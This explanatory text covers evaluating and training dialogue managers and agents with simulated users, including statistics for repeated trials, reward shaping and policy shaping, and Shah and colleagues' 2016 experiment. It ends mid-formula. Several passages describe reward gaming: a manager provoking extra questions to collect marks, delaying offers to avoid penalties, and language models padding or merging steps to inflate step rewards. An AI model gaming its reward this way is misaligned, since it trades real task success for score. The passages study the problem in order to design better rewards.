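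Turn-level accuracy is imperfect too, because the policy influences which questions the user asks. The user can only check a restaurant that the policy has offered, so a policy that makes early offers may get more confirm questions than one that asks for every constraint first, and the questions may be about different slots. Two versions can therefore differ in accuracy partly because they were asked different questions.

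When simulated users repeat an unanswered question, one failure is counted several times. If 50 users each have one question, and 25 get the right answer immediately while the other 25 ask three times without success, only 25 of the 100 replies are correct, although half the users got their answer. The share of users who got the right answer is therefore a useful second measure. The standard error should be based on the number of dialogues, because replies in the same dialogue are not independent.

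Another solution is to test single replies on a fixed list of situations. The researcher records conversations up to a question that asks for confirmation, and every policy chooses the next action from the same state. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) notes that recorded dialogues are suitable for judging individual replies. Because all policies answer the same questions, their accuracies can be compared in pairs, but the test doesn't show whether a policy can recover after a wrong answer.

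### New goals and new behaviours

Testing a policy on new seeds does not necessarily test it on new behaviour. Drawing another 1,000 pairs of goal and profile would produce users new to the policy, but with Sim1 none of them would ask a confirm question.

A researcher can separate the two effects by holding some goals back from training, such as certain combinations of cuisine and location, and testing the policy on old and new goals with both simulators. On old goals, the difference between the Sim1 and Sim2 scores measures the effect of the new act. With Sim1, the difference between the scores on old and new goals measures the effect of the new goals. If the score on new goals with Sim2 is lower than the score on old goals with Sim1 by more than the sum of these effects, the policy has additional trouble with the combination.

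Shah and colleagues drew goals at random for both training and testing and do not report reserving any for testing, so their design mainly tests the new act. If a policy's input records only which slots the user has filled, an unfamiliar cuisine can't affect it, because requests for Thai and Indian food produce the same input. Language-model agents read the request itself, so new goals are a more serious test for them.

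The combined effect can be much larger than either alone. Casanueva and colleagues compared standard simulated users with unfriendly ones, who volunteer hardly any information, in several kinds of task. The table gives success rates after 4,000 training dialogues for a handcrafted policy and two learning methods, GP-SARSA and eNAC. GP-SARSA estimates the value of each action with a Gaussian process, a statistical method, and eNAC uses a gradient to adjust the policy, as REINFORCE does.

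| Policy | Restaurants, standard users | Restaurants, unfriendly users | Laptops, standard users | Laptops, unfriendly users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP-SARSA | 95.1% | 93.8% | 68.3% | 39.5% |
| eNAC | 90.8% | 91.6% | 76.6% | 75.8% |
| Handcrafted | 96.7% | 95.9% | 89.6% | 85.1% |

With GP-SARSA, unfriendly users lowered success by 1.3 points on the restaurant task and by 28.8 points on the laptop task. Someone who tested only on restaurants would have concluded that unfriendly users hardly matter. The drop was probably larger for laptops because users can specify up to eleven constraints for a laptop but only three for a restaurant, so the policy has to ask many more questions when a user volunteers nothing. Neither drop shows how policies cope with unfamiliar users, because each learned policy was tested on the same kind of user it had trained with.

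Newer benchmarks sometimes change both the users' behaviour and the subject of the tasks. *CAST* (2026) tests tool-using agents on $\tau$-trait, an extension of $\tau$-bench that gives simulated customers personas and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. If an agent does worse on telehealth in $\tau$-trait than on retail in $\tau$-bench, either the personas or the subject could be responsible. Comparing retail tasks with and without personas would isolate the effect of behaviour.

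### Variation between training runs

Evaluation seeds reduce the role of luck in testing a policy, but not in training it. Two training runs with identical settings produce different policies because their starting weights, sampled actions and simulated users differ. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the whole training process five times and averaged the accuracies. Casanueva and colleagues trained each method ten times per task and tested each resulting policy in 500 dialogues.

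If success rates vary between training runs with a standard deviation $\sigma$, then the average of $R$ runs, each tested in $n$ dialogues, has a standard error of approximately

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{R} + \frac{p(1-p)}{Rn}}$$

This ignores the small error that all runs share when they use the same seeds. With $\sigma$ = 5 points, a success rate of 90%, five runs and 1,000 test dialogues per run, the standard error is 2.3 points. Using ten times as many test dialogues lowers it only to 2.2 points, while doubling the training runs lowers it to 1.6. The spread can be much larger than 5 points with an unfamiliar user, as it was for Kreyssig and colleagues' policies.

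The paired calculation for A and B therefore supports a claim about those two policies, but not about the methods that produced them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when agents are compared on one run each, a small p-value can describe the two runs correctly without showing that one method is better. To compare two training methods, a researcher needs several runs of each and should treat each run's average as a single observation.

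Results also depend on when training stops. In one of Casanueva and colleagues' restaurant tasks, where the policy could choose any action without the usual restrictions, eNAC averaged 83.6% after 4,000 dialogues but only 49.4% after 10,000. Each figure comes from 5,000 test dialogues, so testing error is below one percentage point and can't explain the fall. Casanueva and colleagues suspect that they had tuned the settings too closely to training with 4,000 dialogues.

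### Overfitting to a reused set

A policy can overfit a fixed set of test users. The risk is greatest when the researcher also optimises the policy on that set, as in PEGASUS, because the search may find actions that happen to work with those particular goals and random numbers. Strens and Moore observed this overfitting. In an earlier paper, *Direct Policy Search Using Paired Statistical Tests* (Strens and Moore, 2001), they reported that policies generalised better when the scenarios changed during learning or when the comparison used a different statistic.

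Shah and colleagues switched off learning during tests, which prevents the policy from training directly on the seeds. But a developer who keeps the best-scoring version still selects partly for luck. Suppose 50 versions each have a true success rate of 90%, and each gets 1,000 test dialogues. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 92%. Shared seeds make this effect somewhat smaller because some of the luck is common to all versions.

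The effect is far larger for turn-level accuracy. If each of 50 versions has a true accuracy of 50% and answers 50 confirm questions, the best will score about 66%. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by reporting accuracy throughout training instead of only its highest value.

The simplest protection is a second set of seeds, which the developer uses only after choosing a version. Running the final candidates on the same new seeds keeps the advantage of pairing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recommends benchmarks that generate new test cases over those that use fixed lists. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) describes a generator that builds customer-service tasks from small components and can check the results automatically.

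Errors in a fixed set also affect every test that uses it. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of $\tau$-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers in the key or ambiguous instructions. Agents scored much higher on the corrected set. Pairing can't remove such errors, because an agent that gives the right answer loses the comparison when the key is wrong.

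### Repeated trials with language-model users

When a language model plays the user, the seed is usually a written task. In the original $\tau$-bench (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the instructions fix the customer's identity, request and preferences, and the database always starts in the same state. The customer's messages still vary, because the model samples them at temperature 1.0. The same customer may give an order number immediately in one trial and only after a question in another. Yao and colleagues wrote the tasks so that only one final database state is correct, however the conversation goes.

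Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't make the conversation repeatable. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times per configuration on 500 programming tasks, 60,000 runs in total. Even with no simulated user, the scores from single runs of the same agent spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points, and temperature 0 did not remove this variation. Small rounding differences, which depend on how the hardware divides up the work, can change which word the model chooses.

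A small change in wording can decide whether an agent solves a task. In two runs at temperature 0, an agent produced the same first 93 tokens. It then wrote slightly different sentences about where to look, and searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other. Only the run with the wider search solved the task. In a conversation with a simulated user, either the agent or the simulated user can introduce such a difference, so researchers have to run each task more than once.

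Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for repeated trials called pass^k, the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of $k$ independent attempts. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ trials on a task, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. With six successes in eight trials, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of trials contain two successes, so pass^2 is 54%. Squaring the success rate of 75% would give 56%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

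GPT-4o, the best agent in those 2024 tests, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of solving every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks almost every time and others only occasionally. A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on a few kinds of request or at random on all of them.

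Pass^k is still in use. *CAST* reports it for both $\tau$-bench and $\tau$-trait. *SEATauBench* (2026), an adaptation of $\tau^2$-Bench to Southeast Asian languages, runs three trials per task and divides pass^3 by the ordinary success rate to separate consistency from ability. The separation is only partial, because a higher chance of success also makes the results more consistent. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task gets a ratio of 0.81, and one with a 50% chance gets 0.25.

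Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. They run each task five times, calculate the share $\hat{p}$ of successful runs, and average $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Five runs are few for this purpose, since even a task decided by a coin toss would score 0.2 on average. Consistency was low for all 15 models tested, including some released in 2026, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

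The number of trials needed depends on the size of the improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each agent needs about

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of the whole benchmark, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median $\sigma$ of 1.5 points, which means 9 runs per agent for a 2-point improvement and 36 for a 1-point improvement. Their benchmark had 500 tasks. If results on a 50-task benchmark were equally random from task to task, $\sigma$ would be about 4.7 points, and a 2-point improvement would take about 90 runs.

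Few evaluations come close to this. Yao and colleagues ran at least three trials per task, and Rabanser and colleagues ran five, with error bars of one standard error. According to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025), many benchmark results come from a single run and have no error bars.

*VitaBench* (2025), a set of interactive tasks with simulated users, bases its number of runs on a pilot experiment. Its developers ran 32 trials and measured how far the average of $k$ randomly chosen trials differed from the average of all 32. Because the $k$ trials are part of the 32, this underestimates the squared error by an eighth for $k$ = 4 and by half for $k$ = 16.

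More trials of the same tasks can't compensate for having few tasks. Suppose an agent solves 60% of 50 tasks, and half the variance in its results comes from differences in difficulty between tasks and half from chance within each task. As an estimate of success on similar new tasks, the 60% has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points with one trial per task, 5.4 with five, and 4.9 even with unlimited trials. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* proposes the between-task share of the variance, called the intraclass correlation (0.5 here), as a standard measure of an agent's consistency.

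When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the variation in task difficulty cancels out, as it does with EvalSeeds. The researcher can average each agent's trials on each task, subtract one agent's average from the other's, and calculate the standard error from those differences. The result applies only to the simulated user in the test, and a different user model can change an agent's score by several points.

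## Turning a judge's correction into a change of policy

Sim2's users carry on when the manager answers a confirm question wrongly, so the task reward does little to correct that reply. Shah and colleagues therefore also train the manager on a judge's marks of +1 or −1 for individual actions. Training can either add each mark to the reward or treat it as evidence about which action is right.

### Who gives the marks

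The judge can be the user, who knows the goal but can't see the database. A user who asks whether Sakoon serves lunch will notice if the manager ignores the question, but can't check whether a "yes" is true. The judge can also be an observer, who can look up which meals Sakoon serves but has to infer the user's goal from the conversation. If the manager asks about the price range, an observer may mark the question as right even though this user doesn't care about price. Observers can follow a conversation live or rate it later from a log, when the policy may already have changed.

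In the 2016 experiment, the simulated user is the judge. It marks whether the manager answered the confirm question, not whether the answer was true, so a user can give these marks without access to the database.

### The mark as an extra reward

Reward shaping adds the judge's mark to the reward for the marked turn. Shah and colleagues add +0.5 or −0.5, then apply the REINFORCE update as before.

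In a successful six-turn dialogue, the manager might answer a confirm question wrongly on turn 4. Without a mark, the return from that turn is 1 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.91. With a baseline of 0.75, the wrong answer gets a weight of +0.16 and becomes more likely. A mark lowers the return to 0.41 and the weight to −0.34, so the answer becomes less likely.

The change is small, though. Suppose the policy gives the habitual wrong answer a probability of 60%, the right answer 5% and everything else, treated here as one action, 35%. If the update acts directly on the actions' scores with a step size of 0.1, this dialogue lowers the wrong answer's probability to about 59.4%. The right answer stays at about 5%, because the update raises each of the other two scores in proportion to that action's current probability, so most of the lost probability goes to everything else.

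The judge also marks only the action the manager took, so a −1 identifies a wrong reply but not the right one. If the manager has a 5% chance of choosing the right reply, it needs 20 such questions on average to earn its first +1.

Marks also affect earlier actions, because each action's return includes all later rewards. In the six-turn dialogue, the mark on turn 4 lowers the return of the opening question from 0.82 to 0.32 and its weight from +0.07 to −0.43. The update therefore penalises a sensible opening question more than the wrong answer. If the opening question does not influence the later mistake, this effect averages out over many dialogues, but until then it adds noise.

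### When marks are worth more than success

Reward shaping can also raise the return for undesirable behaviour. Each right answer to a confirm question adds 0.5, or 0.47 after the 0.03 turn penalty. Answering five extra questions correctly therefore adds 2.35, more than the 2-point difference between success and failure. An eleven-turn dialogue that fails but contains five right answers returns −1 − 0.33 + 2.5 = 1.17, while a six-turn success without such questions returns 0.82. A manager might provoke more questions by offering restaurants before it knows what the user wants. These figures are calculated from the published rewards, without discounting, and Shah and colleagues don't report that any policy behaved this way.

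Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999 how to add rewards without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns a value to every state, and each added reward is the (discounted) value of the next state minus that of the current one, so going round in a circle earns nothing. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues point out in *Policy Shaping* (2013) that feedback from people, which may be rare or mistaken, doesn't meet this condition. In their tests of reward shaping on the road-crossing game Frogger, the player could get stuck in an endless loop if a piece of feedback was worth more than 1 point, even though winning was worth 500.

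The same problem affects language models that receive a reward for each step of a solution. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and adding a second model's score for each step. The trained model began to write many short, pointless steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and solved fewer problems than a model rewarded only for correct final answers.

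One of Gao and colleagues' remedies caps the reward for each step at zero, so the manager is penalised for bad steps but earns nothing for good ones. In the restaurant search, five extra confirm questions would then lower the total reward by 0.15 points. But a manager that often answers users' questions about a restaurant wrongly could avoid penalties by delaying its offers, since users can only ask about a restaurant after the manager has offered it.

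Using the share of correct steps instead of their sum does not solve the problem either. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) based 40% of the reward on this share, and their model split simple operations into many small steps. One mistake in four steps leaves 75% correct, while one in twenty leaves 95%. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the model put its whole solution into one step. *Stop Summation* (2025) proposes valuing a step by the lowest reward still to come, so that extra good steps add nothing. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that this substantially reduces the problem.

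### The mark as evidence

Griffith and colleagues' alternative, policy shaping, keeps the marks out of the reward. It uses them to estimate the probability that an action is right. Suppose that, before any marks, an action is as likely to be right as wrong, and that each mark is correct with probability $C$, independently of the others. $C$ is the judge's consistency. If the action is right, the probability of $p$ positive and $n$ negative marks is proportional to $C^p(1-C)^n$. If it is wrong, the probability is proportional to $(1-C)^pC^n$. Bayes' rule then gives

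$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \frac{C^d}{C^d + (1-C)^d}, \qquad d = p - n$$

Only the difference $d$ between positive and negative marks matters.

| $d$ | $C$ = 0.95 | $C$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

The manager multiplies this probability by the one from its learned policy, does the same for every other action, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1. It then samples its action from the result. Suppose the policy from the earlier example has received one +1 for the right answer and one −1 for the habitual wrong one:

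| Action | Marks | Learned policy | Combined, $C$ = 0.95 | Combined, $C$ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +1 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Habitual wrong answer | −1 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Everything else | none | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

With $C$ = 0.95, for example, the product for the right answer is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 and the three products add up to 0.2525, so the manager will now give the right answer about one time in five instead of one in twenty. Like reward shaping, policy shaping depends on marks for actions the manager has taken. But a mark takes full effect the next time the manager is in the same state, whereas reward shaping changed the probability of the wrong answer by less than one percentage point.

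The formula is better at ruling out wrong actions than at promoting right ones. An unmarked action has a factor of 0.5, and positive marks can never raise it above 1, so praise can at most double an action's weight relative to unmarked ones. If the judge praised the right action and marked nothing else, that action's probability would rise from 0.05 to no more than 0.095.

Griffith and colleagues derive this formula, but their own programs use a different one, which assumes that every state has exactly one right action. Each action's weight is then $(C/(1-C))^d$, up to a common factor. With $C$ = 0.95, one positive mark multiplies the weight by 19 and one negative mark divides it by 19. In the example, the probability of the right answer rises to 0.71, or to 0.21 with $C$ = 0.75. The assumption suits a confirm question, which has one right answer, but it suits other turns less well. If asking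 for the area and offering a restaurant are both reasonable, praise for one makes the other much less likely. Shah and colleagues use the first formula, which allows several right actions.

### What the first tests found

Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Frogger and Pac-Man. A simulated judge, based on a person's list of the best action in each state, gave marks at a set frequency and with a set consistency. Each result is an average over 500 runs of 300 games each. The table shows the gain over learning without a judge, as a fraction of the maximum possible reward.

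| Judge | Pac-Man, reward shaping | Pac-Man, policy shaping | Frogger, reward shaping | Frogger, policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks every action, always correctly | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.45 |
| Marks 10% of actions, always correctly | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Marks every action, 55% correctly | −0.47 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Marks half of the actions, 80% correctly | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

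The names of the two middle cases in the published table contradict the settings printed below them. The rows here follow the names, which match the paper's discussion.

Policy shaping did better in seven of the eight comparisons, and the difference in the eighth is small compared with the variation between runs. When the marks were almost random, they had practically no effect under policy shaping, while reward shaping made the Pac-Man player much worse than one without a judge.

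Some of this advantage comes from better information. Griffith and colleagues gave policy shaping the judge's true consistency, but they chose the size of the shaping reward for a perfect judge and kept it for the unreliable ones. A smaller reward would probably have done less damage. They argue that the right size depends on both the judge and the task, so a developer would have to find it again whenever either changed. In a larger version of Frogger, with 33,360 states and a judge who was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still helped without any adjustment, while reward shaping with its old settings had almost no effect.

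In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues replaced the simulated judge with 26 volunteers, who watched recorded Pac-Man games and marked the player's moves. The algorithm assumed that each mark had a 0.7 probability of being correct ($C$ = 0.7). On two boards, players trained without marks averaged 426 and 354 points over 1,000 games. Marks from a simulated judge raised these averages to 444 and 372, and marks from people raised them to 462 and 413. The simulated judge was based on only one way to win and rejected moves that were part of another, while people accepted both. A rule-based judge in a dialogue experiment could have the same weakness if it accepted only one of several good replies.

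The volunteers gave no mark about 30% of the time. Players learned faster when the algorithm treated silence as approval, even when the volunteers had been told silence would count as criticism. This may not hold for other tasks, because the recorded moves were better than random ones, so treating any of them as good helped by itself.

### Repeated errors, unknown consistency and unmarked states

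The formula assumes that a judge's errors are independent. Cederborg and colleagues note that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. Suppose an observer wrongly believes that a confirm question calls for a new offer, and marks the right answer −1 three times. With $C$ = 0.75, the formula gives a 3.6% probability that the answer is right. But the three marks reflect a single misunderstanding and should count as one, which would give 25%. Marks from several people help only if those people don't share the misunderstanding.

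An early error by the judge can also delay or prevent its own correction. If the right answer starts with a probability of 5% and first receives a mistaken −1, its probability falls to 0.5% with $C$ = 0.95. The manager would then need about 190 such questions, on average, before it tried the answer again and the judge could correct the mark. With $C$ = 0.75, it would need about 39, and with $C$ = 1, it would never try the answer again.

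A developer rarely knows $C$ in advance. Griffith and colleagues tested wrong values of $C$ with a judge who was right 80% of the time. Assuming 0.55 lost nearly all the benefit, while assuming 1.0 made learning faster in these two games. But they warn that too high a value can lead to a worse final policy, especially when marks are rare.

*Online Feature Selection for Activity Recognition using Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Feedback* (2019) estimates $C$ during training instead. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, tested such a method on Pac-Man with eight simulated judges, whose marks were right between 20% and 90% of the time. If the algorithm currently gives an action the probability $P$ of being right, and the action has $p$ positive and $n$ negative marks, the new estimate is

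$$C = \frac{P\,p + (1-P)\,n}{p+n}$$

The algorithm then uses this value to update $P$, repeats both steps, and averages the results over the states it visits. With $P$ = 0.9, three positive marks and one negative mark give a first estimate of 0.7. The estimates approached the true values for all eight judges. A judge who was right 20% of the time was as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the algorithm learned to reverse the marks.

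This method could go wrong on unfamiliar behaviour. At the start, $P$ is the learned policy's probability for the action. If the policy gives the right answer to a confirm question a probability of 0.05 and the judge marks that answer +1, the first estimate of the judge's consistency for that action is 5%. The algorithm would treat the judge as unreliable because the policy is wrong. Marks on familiar turns, where the policy and the judge agree, should offset this low estimate in the average, so the judge has to mark those turns too.

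The marks also have limited reach because they are stored in a table with one entry per state-action pair. When the question about Sakoon's lunch menu comes up in the restaurant search, each of the other four constraints may be known or unknown, and one, two, or at least three restaurants may match. The same question can therefore arise in up to 48 states, even before counting differences in the system's previous act. A mark in one of these states does not directly affect the other 47. The network may still learn the correction indirectly, because its training dialogues now contain more right answers and it shares weights between similar states.

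Shah and colleagues suggest training a network on the stored marks to predict marks for new states. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz built such a network in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, treating the marks as uncertain evidence of an action's true quality. In simulated tests, their method matched or outperformed the alternatives on average. However, when a network generalises from the marks, a mistaken one can also affect predictions for states that the judge never saw.

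### Marks that depend on the current policy

Policy shaping also assumes that a judge would give the same action the same mark at any point in training. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people don't. The researchers asked participants recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, the participants moved a slider between −50 (punishment) and +50 (praise).

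In the first two rounds, the dog either walked through the forbidden squares, took a safe detour, or took the best route. In the third round, it took the detour in all three groups. The first step of that round was therefore the same action in the same state, but the average marks differed:

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Average mark for the first step of the detour |
|---|---|
| Walked through forbidden squares | +9.8 |
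| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

People praised the detour when it was an improvement and criticised it when it was not. A judge might do the same with a dialogue manager that answers a question about lunch with "Which restaurant do you mean?" If the manager usually ignores such questions, the reply is an improvement and may earn a +1. Once the manager usually answers them, the same reply may earn a −1. Policy shaping adds these marks together as if they were conflicting evidence about whether the reply is good, regardless of what the manager usually does.

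MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such marks resemble the advantage function, which compares an action with the policy's average performance in the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the policy chooses the action. Suppose the expected return is 0.2 for ignoring the lunch question, 0.5 for asking which restaurant the user means, and 0.8 for answering. The clarifying question then has an advantage of about +0.3 if the manager almost always ignores the lunch question, and about −0.3 if it almost always answers. In the second case, the advantage of answering is close to zero, which fits the observation that people praise a learner less once it has mastered something.

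Their algorithm, COACH, replaces $v_t - b$ in the policy-gradient update with the judge's mark. In the basic form of COACH, a mark affects only the action it refers to, whereas in reward shaping it also affects earlier turns. If the judge stops praising right answers once they are routine, COACH stops reinforcing them. If people's marks equal the advantage, COACH converges to a policy that no small change can improve. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each. The researchers did not compare COACH with policy shaping. Like reward shaping, it changes the policy only gradually.

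Later work has largely accepted that people's marks depend on the current policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to deep networks, and *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this dependence as a general property of human feedback. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea beyond human judges. It argues that any signal measured against the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people rated players of three computer games, and often gave nearly identical behaviour very different ratings at different times. Changing expectations could explain some of this variation, but so could inattention.

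How far the objection applies to a dialogue manager may depend on what the judge is asked. MacGlashan and colleagues' participants were training a dog with treats and scolding, a setup that encourages people to reward progress. Cederborg and colleagues' volunteers watched recordings of a player that didn't learn from their feedback, and pressed a button for "correct action" or "bad action". Judging whether a reply answered the question about lunch is an even narrower task, and people may do it much the same way throughout training.

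When marks do shift, Shah and colleagues suggest giving older ones less weight. Suppose the clarifying question has ten early positive marks and two recent negative ones. With equal weights, $d$ is 8, and the formula gives a probability of almost 100% that the action is right. If each early mark counts for a tenth as much as a recent one, $d$ is −1, and with $C$ = 0.75 the probability falls to 25%. But the manager also loses evidence about replies that were right all along, so the judge may have to mark them again.

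## The 2016 experiment on an unseen kind of question

Shah and colleagues compared reward shaping with policy shaping on a kind of question that was absent from the dialogue manager's early training, such as the one about Sakoon's lunch menu. They presented the work at a workshop, called the results preliminary and described the restaurant search as a toy task. The user, the judge and the expert whose dialogues the manager first copies are all programs.

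### Training in two stages

The manager's neural network has two hidden layers. Its inputs are the latest user and system acts, the slots already specified and the number of matching restaurants.

In the first stage, the rule-based expert manager held 50 dialogues with Sim1, the simulated user that never asks a confirm question. The network learned to copy the expert's actions by supervised learning. It picked up the basic routine of asking for constraints and then offering a restaurant, which left fewer actions to consider later. If the confirm act has its own input, that input was zero in all 50 dialogues, so this stage did not train its weights.

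In the second stage, the manager practised with Sim2, which can use every act. The manager received the usual task reward and the simulated user's marks for its replies to confirm questions. Each round had 2,000 training dialogues, followed by 1,000 test dialogues with the fixed users of EvalSeeds. A run had 50 rounds, or 100,000 training dialogues. Shah and colleagues averaged the turn-level accuracies over five complete runs.

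The experiment had three arms, meaning versions of the manager trained under different conditions:

| Arm | What happens to a mark | How the manager chooses actions in training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Adds +0.5 or −0.5 to the reward for that turn | Usually takes the most probable action, sometimes a random one |
| Policy shaping, $C$ = 0.95 | Goes into a table, where the formula treats it as 95% reliable | Samples from the network's probabilities, reweighted by the table |
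| Policy shaping, $C$ = 0.75 | Goes into a table, where the formula treats it as 75% reliable | Samples in the same way |

Three arms with five runs each make 1.5 million training dialogues, which would be out of the question with people.

### The learning curves

Policy shaping with $C$ = 0.95 quickly learned to answer confirm questions, and with $C$ = 0.75 it learned more slowly. Reward shaping was much slower than both. Shah and colleagues explain that the reward-shaping manager has to find the right replies by random exploration. They also argue that a single network can't make full use of the marks when it must also optimise the long-term reward.

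Task completion was high from the start and stayed level in all three arms. The average number of turns also stayed level. The manager had already learned from the 50 expert dialogues to offer suitable restaurants. That is enough to complete the task, because Sim2 ignores wrong answers and continues the dialogue.

Shah and colleagues reasonably treat the level completion rate as a check that the marks did no harm to the manager's main task. The rate was unlikely to show a benefit, though, because answering a confirm question correctly makes so little difference to it. Earlier in the paper, they define a successful dialogue more strictly, as one that also satisfies all the user's requests for information. Suppose the manager finds a suitable restaurant in 95% of dialogues, 30% of dialogues contain one confirm question, and accuracy on these questions rises from 20% to 90%. Completion would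 stay at 95% under the looser definition. Under the stricter one, it would rise from 72% to 92% if confirm questions count as requests.

### The cost compared with expert dialogues

To judge how many dialogues this kind of learning needs, Shah and colleagues trained the same network by supervised learning alone, on 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 dialogues between the expert manager and Sim2. Policy shaping with $C$ = 0.95 needed 10,000 dialogues of its own to match the accuracy of the network trained on 5,000 expert dialogues, and 46,000 to match the network trained on 10,000. Their estimate of two to five times as many dialogues comes from these ratios, 2 and 4.6.

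Getting from the first level of accuracy to the second took 36,000 more dialogues with marks or 5,000 more with experts, a ratio of 7.2. If an expert dialogue costs five times as much as a marked one, the total cost of reaching the second level is equivalent to 46,000 marked dialogues with marks and 50,000 with experts, so marks are slightly cheaper overall. But for a developer who had already reached the first level, the remaining step would cost the equivalent of 36,000 marked dialogues with marks and only 25,000 with experts. Two accuracy levels are too few to establish a trend, but the ratio clearly depends on how accurate the manager has to be.

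Shah and colleagues think marks may still be cheaper because ordinary users or untrained crowd workers can give them, while expert dialogues require people trained to play the assistant. They add that dialogues between people are noisier than those of a rule-based expert, so supervised learning would probably do worse when trained on human dialogues.

Marks from people would be noisier than a simulated judge's, too, and the estimate comes from the arm that did best with a simulated judge. At the pace of Gašić and colleagues' telephone trial, a live system would also need almost three months to collect 10,000 dialogues and just over a year to collect 46,000. Many early users would get wrong answers, because the manager has to make mistakes before anyone can mark them.

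### Adapting to the question after meeting it

The manager trains with Sim2 throughout the second stage, so by the end of the first round it has already had 2,000 dialogues with users who can ask confirm questions. The experiment therefore measures how fast a policy adapts to a new kind of question once users ask it and a judge marks the replies. Testing the manager on EvalSeeds after the 50 expert dialogues, before any practice with Sim2, would instead measure how well it copes when it first encounters such questions.

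Such a test still wouldn't show whether learning to answer one unfamiliar question prepares the manager for another. To test that, the researchers would have to withhold a second act, such as `negate`, which rejects an offer, and introduce it only after the manager has learned to answer confirm questions. They could then compare its progress with that of a manager that hadn't gone through the first adaptation.

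The experiment may also make adaptation look easier than it usually is. The manager had copied 50 dialogues but had not practised with Sim1 by reinforcement learning. A policy in use would normally have practised with its simulator for thousands of dialogues, which can make a rarely needed reply much less probable. If long practice has reduced the probability of the right answer from 5% to 0.6% (the value in the earlier price question example), the manager tries it once in about 170 confirm questions instead of once in 20. Training separate managers on 50, 5,000 and 100,000 dialogues with Sim1 before switching them to Sim2 would show how much long practice slows adaptation.

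### A judge that is always right

The simulated judge applies a fixed rule for what counts as a right reply. Whoever writes that rule already knows the right answer and could add it to the manager directly, so the judge is useful only as a stand-in for a person who notices a mistake the designers did not foresee. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions assume ideal feedback.

The three researchers later patented the method for Google. Their patent, *Turn-based reinforcement learning for dialog management* (Hakkani-Tur, Heck and Shah, 2019), describes what real marks might look like. They could come from explicit comments, such as "that is correct", or from indirect signs. An irritated tone of voice, a sudden change of subject or a shake of the head on camera could count as a negative mark, and a direct answer to the system's question as a positive one. Many of these marks would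 be wrong. For example, a user who has just learned that Sakoon serves lunch may change the subject because the answer was good.

In the arm with $C$ = 0.75, the marks were probably all correct and only the value in the formula changed. Shah and colleagues write that they assume regular and consistent feedback, and they describe no step that reverses marks. But they also write that $C$ sets the consistency of the received feedback, which could mean that a quarter of the marks in this arm were wrong. If all the marks were correct, the arm shows what happens when the manager gives too little weight to correct feedback, and doesn't test an unreliable judge.

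Either version would make learning slower, so the order of the curves doesn't reveal which one the researchers used. Each positive mark multiplies the odds that an action is right by $C/(1-C)$, which is 19 for $C$ = 0.95 and 3 for $C$ = 0.75. If all marks are correct, the manager with $C$ = 0.75 needs

$$\frac{\ln 19}{\ln 3} \approx 2.7$$

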